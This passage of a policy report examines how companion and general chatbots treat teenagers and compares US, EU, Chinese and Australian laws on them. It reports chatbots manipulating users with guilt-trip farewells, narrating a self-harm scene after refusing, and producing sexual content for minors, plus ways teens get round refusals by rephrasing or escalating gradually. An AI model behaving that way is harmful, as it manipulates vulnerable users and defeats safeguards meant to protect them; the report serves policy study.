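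The limits on role-play had gaps too. ChatGPT refused openly romantic requests, but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as a partner would. It also said it wouldn't role-play a scene in which someone threatened to harm themselves with a gun, but then narrated the scene. Some other products do worse. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was poor at identifying minors and frequently produced sexual and violent material. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* quotes a user whose companion kept using sexual language after the user said they were underage.

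OpenAI also promised reminders to take breaks. In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, the testers saw two, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The software apparently measures the length of each chat separately, so a teenager who keeps opening new ones could talk for hours without a reminder.

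Telling users that they are talking to an AI prevents one kind of deception, but it is unlikely to prevent attachment, since some adults in the four-week trials became attached despite knowing this.

### Why long conversations are harder to make safe

As a conversation grows, the company's safety instructions make up a smaller share of the text that the model works from, and the software may shorten or drop early messages, including any in which a teenager mentioned self-harm. Models also tend to continue established patterns, so they may be less likely to refuse a request after 200 messages of affectionate role-play than in a first reply. Users can approach a forbidden subject gradually. One of the fictional teenagers in the alert test was refused an answer about self-harm, then asked again, first as a school project and then as a question about cooking.

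Studies reviewed by Saha and colleagues found that systems could forget earlier instructions or break their own limits in longer conversations. OpenAI has warned that safety training may degrade over a long exchange. After an earlier watchdog test, it also said that some chats "may start out benign or exploratory" and later become more sensitive, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. None of these statements gives the rate of unsafe replies at different conversation lengths, which parents and researchers would need to judge the risk.

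OpenAI now includes tests of how its models treat minors in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The Youth AI Safety Institute welcomes this but says the company has published no safety data for individual features of the teenage mode. In the Institute's own tests, ChatGPT generally withheld dangerous instructions, even though some conversations lasted an hour. These results are mildly reassuring, but the test conversations were much shorter than Adam Raine's, which continued for months.

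### Designs that nobody has tested for long enough

The review by Saha and colleagues covers 52 measures for protecting young people from AI. Of these, 24 were only proposals, and researchers had evaluated 13, often by checking technical accuracy rather than whether the measures reduced harm to children. For companion chatbots, the ideas include giving characters less elaborate life stories, building natural stopping points into conversations and encouraging users to contact other people. None of the studies tested such a design long enough to show whether it reduces attachment or dependence.

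The studies also never tested a safeguard after young people had had time to learn how to get around it, even though children in several of them found workarounds, such as rephrasing a blocked request. The review mostly covers research on how people use computers, and Saha and colleagues say it under-represents clinical and industry work. Companies may therefore have relevant results that it doesn't include.

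The closest evidence is the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which adults' reliance on the AI depended more on what they discussed with it than on how warm it was. If teenagers respond the same way, stopping a chatbot from implying that it has feelings would reduce their dependence a little. It would probably help less with teenagers who confide in the chatbot every night because they have nobody else to tell.

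## What does US law require of chatbots used by minors?

Congress has passed no law specifically about chatbots and minors, so most of the rules come from the states. Twelve states had some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Early laws in New York and California mainly required companies to tell users that they were talking to a machine and to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. Newer laws in Connecticut, New York and California also restrict how a chatbot may behave towards a minor and prohibit several tactics that companion apps use to keep people from leaving. These restrictions start in 2027, so there is no evidence yet about how well they work.

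### Which chatbots the laws cover

A law's definition of a companion chatbot can matter as much as its rules, because many young people who want emotional support go to ChatGPT rather than a companion app. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

California's first law, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), broadly defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or research, game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. ChatGPT seems to be covered, because it can meet social needs and people don't use it only for research.

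New York's first law is narrower. According to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), a system counts as an AI companion only if it simulates a lasting human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could plausibly argue that this describes ChatGPT.

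Connecticut's definition is close to California's. But the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), usually called SB 5, also exempts a company that supplies a model to another business, to the extent that the supplier doesn't solely decide how the model reaches users. If a small developer builds a companion app on a large company's model, the small developer probably has to comply rather than the large company.

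New York's second law is by far the broadest. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. A bot for customer service or research is exempt only if it can't respond on other subjects. A homework helper that can also discuss a bad day at school therefore counts as a companion, even if its maker doesn't call it one.

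### The first laws: reminders and crisis lines

New York's first law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires an AI companion's operator to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The operator must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and every three hours after that. These rules apply to both adults and minors.

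SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has a similar rule about suicide. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and suggestions.

Neither SB 243 nor New York's law prohibits guilt trips, flattery or pleas to stay. SB 243's extra protections for minors apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies little reason to find out. But unlike New York's law, SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

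The table compares these two laws with the newer ones.

| Law | Takes effect | Rules on manipulation or engagement | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first law | November 2025 | None beyond the reminders that the chatbot isn't human | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Break reminders for known minors | Injured people can sue |
| Connecticut SB 5 | January 2027 | Measures against eight techniques for prolonging use | Attorney general |
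| New York's second law | January 2027 | Bans 12 kinds of feature, including flattery and emotional appeals | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Measures against flattery, romance and pressure to return; time limits | Public prosecutors; harmed children can sue |

### Applying the new rules to a goodbye

Connecticut's law requires operators to take measures against chatbots simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete their account. A close example is "Please don't leave, I need you!", the clearest guilt trip in the audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues. The measures must also address excessive praise, romantic bonding, isolating a minor from friends and family, and asking for money to keep the relationship going.

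California's second law, SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, has a similar list. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or discouraging the child from taking breaks. New York's second law bans emotional appeals and any suggestion that the chatbot has human emotions. A chatbot that tells a child "I need you" could violate the law in all three states.

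The most effective message in the experiments was "But before you go, I want to say one more thing". It contains no expression of feelings or flattery, so it is harder to fit under these rules. Connecticut and California might count it as discouraging a break. New York prohibits output that optimises engagement only if this overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, which this message doesn't obviously do. New York's attorney general could add to the list of prohibited features, but only those that simulate companionship or deceive minors. Legislators seem to have focused on the tactics that look most manipulative, which were not the ones that kept people longest.

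Connecticut's list also applies only to techniques "intended to extend interaction". If a model learned during training to plead with users to stay, the company could argue that nobody intended this. The state could reply that the company knew its training rewarded long conversations, or that a technique qualifies if its function is to extend interaction, and a court may have to decide.

The three laws also differ in how much failure they allow. Connecticut requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards", which is a weak test if those standards are poor. The audit suggests they may be, since five of the six apps used manipulative farewells. California requires reasonable measures, which allows for an occasional slip by a company that has tried hard. New York makes it unlawful to provide a feature that produces a prohibited output at any point in an interaction.

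That could be extremely strict, because a language model's replies vary and no developer can test them all. Suppose a company sends ten million replies a day to minors in New York, and one in 10,000 is flattering. If a court counted each of those 1,000 prohibited replies as a violation and imposed the maximum penalty, the company would owe $25 million for a single day. A court might well treat the feature as one violation instead, and the attorney general may pursue only serious cases, but a cautious company can't rely on either.

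### Where friendliness becomes illegal

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, thinks several of New York's categories are too vague. She asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

New York's law seems to prohibit some ordinary uses of chatbots. It bans output suggesting that the chatbot is a human character, real or fictional. That would have covered the *Game of Thrones* characters that Sewell Setzer talked to, but it would also cover a chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson. The ban on personal opinions would apply to ChatGPT naming a favourite colour. The law also forbids chatbots from claiming a professional relationship or a position of authority, which a tutoring program might do by calling itself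 "your tutor".

Supporters of New York's law see its breadth as a strength. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media told Levy that it was "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". A broad rule is harder to evade, because under a narrower one a company could replace guilt trips with flattery. But the adult trials found that warm, attentive conversation can improve mood, at least briefly. New York's rules could remove some of that benefit for minors along with the manipulation.

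### Memory, time limits and parents

California relies more on default settings. Under SB 1119, a chatbot for minors must by default keep no memory of earlier conversations, send no push notifications, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, which stay in place if no parent has linked an account. Connecticut, Idaho, Nebraska and Georgia require companies to offer tools for managing screen time and account settings, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*.

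The two-hour daily limit covers all the companion chatbots a company controls, so a teenager can't get around it by opening a new chat. But they could spend two hours with one company's chatbot and another two with a rival's. The evidence for the limit is also weak, since the trial by Fang and colleagues couldn't show that heavy use causes loneliness.

New York also bars chatbots for minors from using anything they learned about the user's health, well-being or personal life more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. This would prevent a companion from building the detailed psychological profile that Sewell's mother warned senators about, but it could also make a chatbot less safe. If a teenager mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday evening and asked an ambiguous question on Tuesday, the chatbot would apparently have to answer without taking those thoughts into account. California avoids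 this problem by allowing a chatbot to remember whatever is necessary for the child's safety.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators in California will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the enacted text, if a threat is credible and imminent, the operator must either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child an easy way to reach a crisis helpline directly. It can alert the parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child about the alert. This flexibility would help a teenager with an abusive father, but it also means some parents will never hear of a crisis.

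Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. These requirements could reveal cases that families would otherwise never discover.

Minors in California may have less protection for the first six months of 2027. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour break reminder, and gives no date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but SB 1119's new safeguards start on 1 July 2027. Unless the legislature corrects this, companies will apparently have no specific duty under either law during those six months to remind minors to take breaks. The general rules about suicide and disclosure will still apply.

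### Ban the chatbot or make its maker responsible?

California nearly adopted a much stricter law in 2025. AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). This standard would be hard to meet, because almost any language model can produce such replies if a user tries hard enough. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it could amount to a ban. In his veto message, which the California Legislature later reprinted, he argued that children could not prepare for a world full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether".

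Legislators then considered a general duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. An earlier version of SB 1119 would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors, according to the bill history published by CalMatters (2026). It would also have let families seek punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. The final law contains neither provision.

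The main advantage of a duty of care is that legislators don't have to predict every tactic. If a company's data showed that its chatbot kept thirteen-year-olds awake by saying "one more thing", a general duty could require the company to act even if the phrase wasn't on any list of banned tactics. The company is also the only party with that data. But a company can't be sure what such a duty requires until a court decides, and a small developer might respond by excluding minors altogether.

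The enacted law requires operators to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, document the assessment and take reasonable measures against the risks they find. Independent auditors must check compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies must publish summaries of the audits, but the full reports stay confidential. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032, an exemption that probably applies to most makers of dedicated companion apps. Families can sue only over specific safeguards, such as the crisis protocol and the measures against manipulation, not over a poor risk assessment.

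OpenAI supported SB 1119, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". Technology and business groups opposed New York's bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, but it passed the state Assembly unanimously. OpenAI's support doesn't show that SB 1119 is weak, but SB 1119 does give the company rules it can plan for, including some that resemble features ChatGPT already has.

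### The dispute over age checks

A rule that protects only minors requires a way to identify them. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans have not worked on social media and that legislators should not copy them for chatbots. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, she recommends parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. She also warns that nearly 100 state bills could create inconsistent rules that are hard to follow and still fail to protect children.

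One objection to parental controls is that they protect children least when their parents are absent, busy or contributing to the child's problems. Protective defaults don't depend on parents, but a company still has to identify which users are children or apply the defaults to everyone.

The three states handle age differently. Connecticut requires no age check, but its restrictions apply when an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18. A child who writes that they are 13 presumably gives the operator such a reason, so a company that did nothing for weeks would be taking a legal risk. In California, an operator can either rely on an age range sent by the user's device or app store, or give every user the protections for children. Under the second option, even an adult can't turn on lasting memory or use the chatbot for more than two hours a day until the operator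 knows they are not a child.

New York requires an operator to establish that a user is not a minor before offering any of the features it prohibits for minors. The operator can rely on the user's word only if the user says they are a minor. A twelve-year-old therefore can't get access just by typing a false birth date, but an adult who wants an affectionate companion must give up some privacy. To limit the intrusion, operators must offer at least one method that either needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to them. They must also delete the age data immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

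Besides privacy, these laws raise free-speech concerns. A rule against "personal opinions" restricts what a chatbot can say, while a rule about push notifications regulates how the product works. If courts decide that chatbot output is protected speech, a question Judge Conway's ruling in Sewell's case left open, New York's list is likely to be more vulnerable than California's time limits. But a court could also object to time limits because they restrict access to information.

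### What the federal government can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In January 2025, the advocacy groups Encode, the Young People's Alliance and the Tech Justice Law Project asked it to investigate Replika, alleging that the company used deceptive marketing and designed its companions to make users emotionally dependent. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement.

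Neither the complaint nor the inquiry establishes that a company broke the law. But the inquiry could produce internal evidence, which researchers lack, of whether companies knew that a feature increased dependence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes the inquiry as part of the scrutiny that shaped the state and federal bills of 2025.

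The strictest proposal in Congress is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. Other bills would let minors use chatbots with restrictions. One by Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). In June 2026, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed a broader framework for safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

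Parental control also has critics. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) opposes another federal bill on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Mullin objects that the bill would impose a single federal rule on parents who disagree about how much privacy a sixteen-year-old should have.

The House and Senate have also disagreed about how strict to be. The House overwhelmingly approved a package of online child safety measures on 29 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). Several senators called the package "toothless", and a Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own on chatbots and addictive design (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In mid-November, senators still hoped to attach online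 safety measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

A federal law could also weaken protections for minors by replacing strict state rules with milder ones. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, the bill might give children strong protection in states that have no chatbot law, or it could cancel the rules in New York and Connecticut soon after they take effect and leave only a weak duty in their place.

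President Trump has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with burdensome rules. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that the order doesn't have the same power to override state law as an act of Congress. The order also told officials to leave child safety out of their proposal for a national law replacing state AI rules. This makes the chatbot laws less obvious targets, but companies can still challenge them.

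## How do the European Union, China and other governments regulate human-like AI?

The European Union has banned some kinds of manipulative AI since February 2025, and China and Australia introduced rules on companion chatbots in 2026, while the strictest American rules don't start until 2027. The EU's ban requires proof that a system has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm. China restricts emotional dependence even if no one has been harmed, and Australia's rules mainly cover sexual and other adult material.

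### The EU's ban, element by element

Two bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act apply to both companion apps and general-purpose chatbots. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques, regardless of whom they target. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets the two bans. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding.

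Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use a manipulative technique to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator must establish all of these elements and a plausible causal link between them.

The technique can be subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative". An image that flashes by too fast to notice is subliminal, and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam is deceptive. A guilt trip would have to count as purposefully manipulative, meaning it aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. The Commission includes techniques that people notice but can't resist in this category, so a company couldn't escape the ban just because its chatbot pleads openly.

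The Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, citing the paper by Carroll and colleagues on characterising manipulation. It therefore interprets "purposefully" to mean that the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt, as long as the company has taken appropriate measures against any serious harm that is likely. A company that rewards its model for long sessions would find it hard to argue that the model's nightly pleas for users to stay are incidental.

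A technique materially distorts behaviour when it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. Following EU consumer law, the European Commission normally considers the effect on an average member of the affected group, and accepts that the effect is likely without requiring proof that it occurred. If a system tailors its manipulation to individuals, a regulator can consider the effect on a particular person instead. This could matter for an AI companion that has learned one user's weak points over several months.

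The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To judge whether it is significant, regulators should consider how severe, widespread and lasting it is, and how vulnerable the people affected are. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. Another companion in the guidelines falls outside the ban because, although its human-like design makes it more engaging, it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

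Article 5(1)(b) is easier to apply to minors. A regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired a child's ability to make an informed decision, because immaturity already limits that ability. The Commission gives the example of a system that simulates emotions, fosters unhealthy attachment in children and "manipulates engagement time". The provision still requires significant harm, but a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children.

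A companion app that pleads with users of every age may not fall under Article 5(1)(b), which has an easier test but is meant for systems that target children or aim to exploit their weaknesses. Where the manipulation works regardless of anyone's particular vulnerability, the Commission wants regulators to apply Article 5(1)(a), while taking the effect on children into account. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely.

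### Does the harm threshold miss slow damage?

An obvious criticism of the EU's approach is that a companion chatbot may harm users in steps too small to count as significant. Going to bed half an hour late does a teenager very little harm, but after a year of such evenings the teenager might have worse marks and fewer friends, and no single message would explain why.

The Commission's interpretation partly addresses this criticism. The Commission recognises that psychological harm can accumulate without being immediately apparent, and that short-lived effects can become significant if they occur often.

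But small harms to many people don't add up in the same way. Suppose an app makes a million teenagers lose ten minutes of sleep a night for a month. That is five million hours in total, but only five hours per teenager. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also wants the effect on each individual to be "material and significant". On that reading, the app would probably be legal under Article 5, however many teenagers used it.

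Slow harm is also difficult to prove, because a regulator would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who used a different version of the chatbot. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm chatbot produced about one extra case of possible dependence for every 23 users. It's unclear whether a regulator should call harm "reasonably likely" when each user has only about a 4% chance of it but, in a large group, some users will almost certainly suffer it.

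There are good reasons for a threshold, though. Breaches of Article 5 carry the highest fines in the AI Act, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, so the Commission thinks regulators should interpret the bans narrowly. Without a threshold, the bans could cover systems that few people want to prohibit. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, causing them some discomfort but improving their health.

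Other EU laws can deal with harms below the AI Act's threshold. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law, prohibits misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm. Product safety law can also address lesser risks to mental health. The AI Act's threshold seems defensible if national authorities use these laws against companion apps. Otherwise, a company can manipulate people in small ways every day with little risk of penalty.

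### Saying it's an AI, and checking who is talking to it

The AI Act also requires companies to design their systems so that people know when they are interacting with an AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. National authorities enforce it, together with the Commission's AI Office for the systems it supervises. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

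A regulator doesn't need to measure harm to check whether a companion app discloses that it is an AI, but an app that does so at the start of every conversation could still send messages begging the user not to leave.

In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy, fined Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million for breaking data protection law, not for manipulation. The authority had blocked the app in February 2023, according to *AI*, its statement on the case. At that time, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing people's data, and its privacy policy was inadequate. The company said that minors couldn't use Replika, but it had no way of checking users' ages, at sign-up or later.

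Luka had introduced age checks by the time of the fine, but the authority found them inadequate in several ways. It ordered the company to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and opened a separate investigation into the data used to develop Replika's language model. An appeal was pending when the authority announced the fine.

The authority didn't have to show that Replika had manipulated or harmed anybody. EDPB's *AI*, a summary by the EU's board of data protection authorities, lists only infringements of data protection rules, such as those on lawful processing, transparency and data protection by design. A missing age check is much easier to prove than emotional dependence. But a company could fix all of these problems and still offer a chatbot that makes its users feel guilty.

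### China regulates dependence itself

China published draft rules for human-like AI on 27 December 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw them as a significant expansion of China's AI regulation beyond its earlier focus on controlling content to psychological harms such as addiction. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the final version, the Interim Measures, on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July.

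The final Interim Measures are narrower than the draft, which covered services that simulate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. That might have included almost any chatbot. The final text applies only if the emotional interaction is ongoing. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that it excludes customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction. The law firm thinks the measures probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

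City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full Chinese text, sets out the rules on dependence and manipulation. A provider must not pander to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It must not use psychological manipulation to lead people into unreasonable decisions that damage their interests. It also must not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or encourage addiction. These rules protect adults as well as minors.

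The provider must also tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If it notices signs of excessive dependence, it must display a prominent reminder that an AI is producing the conversation. It must give users an easy way to leave, and when someone asks to leave, it must stop promptly and not obstruct them by continuing the conversation.

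The Interim Measures prohibit virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use any other human-like companion. Providers must take effective measures to identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits and reminders of reality. In this mode, guardians can receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

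If a user of any age seems at risk of suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact. The Interim Measures don't include California's exception for alerts that would put the child at serious risk. A provider could alert someone other than an abusive parent, but only if the child had been able to name such a person.

Unless the law provides otherwise, a provider also needs separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from conversations. This could stop a company from training on what a teenager confides, although it apparently wouldn't prevent training on how long the teenager kept chatting.

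The document that contains these protections also imposes political censorship. The article that prohibits emotional manipulation also prohibits content that incites subversion of the state, promotes "historical nihilism" (roughly, accounts of the past that reject the Communist Party's version) or violates "socialist core values". Training data must conform to those values too. An AI companion in China therefore can't talk freely with users about politics or history, and a provider could use the same monitoring to detect both distress and forbidden opinions. Other governments could copy the rules on dependence without the political ones, but they would still have to decide how closely companies should monitor private conversations.

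### What happened when China's rules took effect

Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that China's two most popular AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down their user-built characters on the day the country's AI companion rules took effect. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million. Users had ten days' notice. Some mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives, and others were angry about losing what they saw as a lover. Some parents were relieved.

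The shutdown went further than the rules required, which still allow adults to have virtual partners. Large companies apparently removed a feature rather than find out what counts as ongoing emotional interaction. Smaller apps kept running, so some users may have moved to them, as people feared would happen when Character.AI excluded minors.

ByteDance, the company behind Doubao, directed Doubao's users to its companion app, Maoxiang. Maoxiang's mode for minors offers only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers. But the privacy policy states only that the app "may" require age verification. China's system of identity numbers should make checking ages easier than in Europe or the United States, yet children can register with an adult's number.

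Providers must submit a safety assessment to regulators before launching a companion service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that this has been done before they list an app. Just Security points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence. A regulator might therefore see how long people use an app but not learn whether they are able to stop.

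Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Interim Measures for unclear definitions and for not specifying exactly which companies are responsible. They also think the rules identify vulnerable people too crudely, and want regulators to consider users' mental state. That would cover a severely depressed 30-year-old, who may need more protection than a contented 17-year-old, but providers would have to collect even more sensitive information to identify such users.

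### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes have covered companion chatbots since 9 March 2026, according to MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026). eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) says that industry drafted the codes and that eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, registered them after deciding that they gave the public appropriate protection.

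A companion chatbot must either be unable to produce material such as sexually explicit content or use appropriate age checks to keep children from accessing that material. It must also provide information about crisis and mental health services. eSafety says a company that ignores a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The codes would address the sexual role-play that researchers found in children's keystrokes, but not guilt-tripping, because it isn't age-restricted material.

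The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 also focuses on types of content, such as pornography and material that encourages self-harm. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that users create and share with each other. On that reading, the Act would cover Character.AI but might not cover a companion that people only talk to in private.

### A month of guilt trips under each law

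Suppose a companion app answers a 15-year-old's goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" every evening for a month, and the teenager stays 40 minutes longer each time, 20 hours in total. The table shows what an authority would have to prove.

| Law | Who would act | What they must show | Useful evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | National market surveillance authority | Manipulation, distorted behaviour, and significant harm or its likelihood | Chat logs, company experiments, health and school records | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
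| GDPR | National data protection authority | Unlawful use of data, such as processing without a legal basis | Sign-up process, privacy policy | €5 million in the Replika case |
| China's Interim Measures | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Obstruction of a request to leave, or a virtual partner or relative for a minor | Chat logs, the character's description | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or an order to stop the service |
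| Australia's codes | eSafety | Adult material without adequate safeguards, or no crisis information | Tests of the app | Up to A$49.5 million for ignoring a direction |

Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, including the teenager's parents. The chat logs would probably be enough to establish a manipulative technique. It would be harder to show that the plea distorted the teenager's behaviour, because the teenager might have stayed anyway to enjoy the conversation. The best evidence would be an experiment in which the company had compared the plea with a polite goodbye. Without one, the authority could cite the study of farewells by De Freitas and colleagues. The company could also cite it in its defence, because the same plea led adults who had just started using the chatbot to send less than one extra message on average.

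The case would then depend on the harm. If the teenager was only tired for a few weeks, an authority might well decide that the harm wasn't significant. The authority would have a much stronger case if school and medical records showed that the teenager had stopped seeing friends or had become very distressed without the app. The company could blame something else, such as the parents' divorce, since the Commission excludes harm from outside causes that a company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The company would be less convincing if it claimed that nobody could have foreseen a problem with guilt trips, because researchers had published an audit of them.

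If the authority can show that the plea was reasonably likely to cause significant harm, it doesn't have to prove that this teenager suffered. Data on thousands of other users might therefore be more useful than one family's account, but the company would hold most of that data.

A consumer authority could act without proving significant harm. It would have to show that the plea was misleading or aggressive and was likely to lead an average consumer to make a commercial decision, such as paying for more messages, that they wouldn't otherwise have made.

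In China, the log of a single evening might be enough to prove a violation. Offering a 15-year-old a virtual girlfriend or boyfriend was illegal, whatever the character said at bedtime. If the character was a friend, the authorities would have to show that the app obstructed the teenager's exit by continuing the conversation. The company could argue that "good night" isn't a request to close the app, or that one more message doesn't stop anybody from leaving. The authorities wouldn't have to measure harm to answer either argument.

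The maximum fine under the AI Act is more than a thousand times the maximum in China, but the Chinese authorities have much less to prove and can order a provider to stop its service if it refuses to comply. China's rule on users leaving a conversation also doesn't depend on emotional language. It could therefore apply to "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept adults chatting longest in the farewell experiments. The new American laws may not cover that line.
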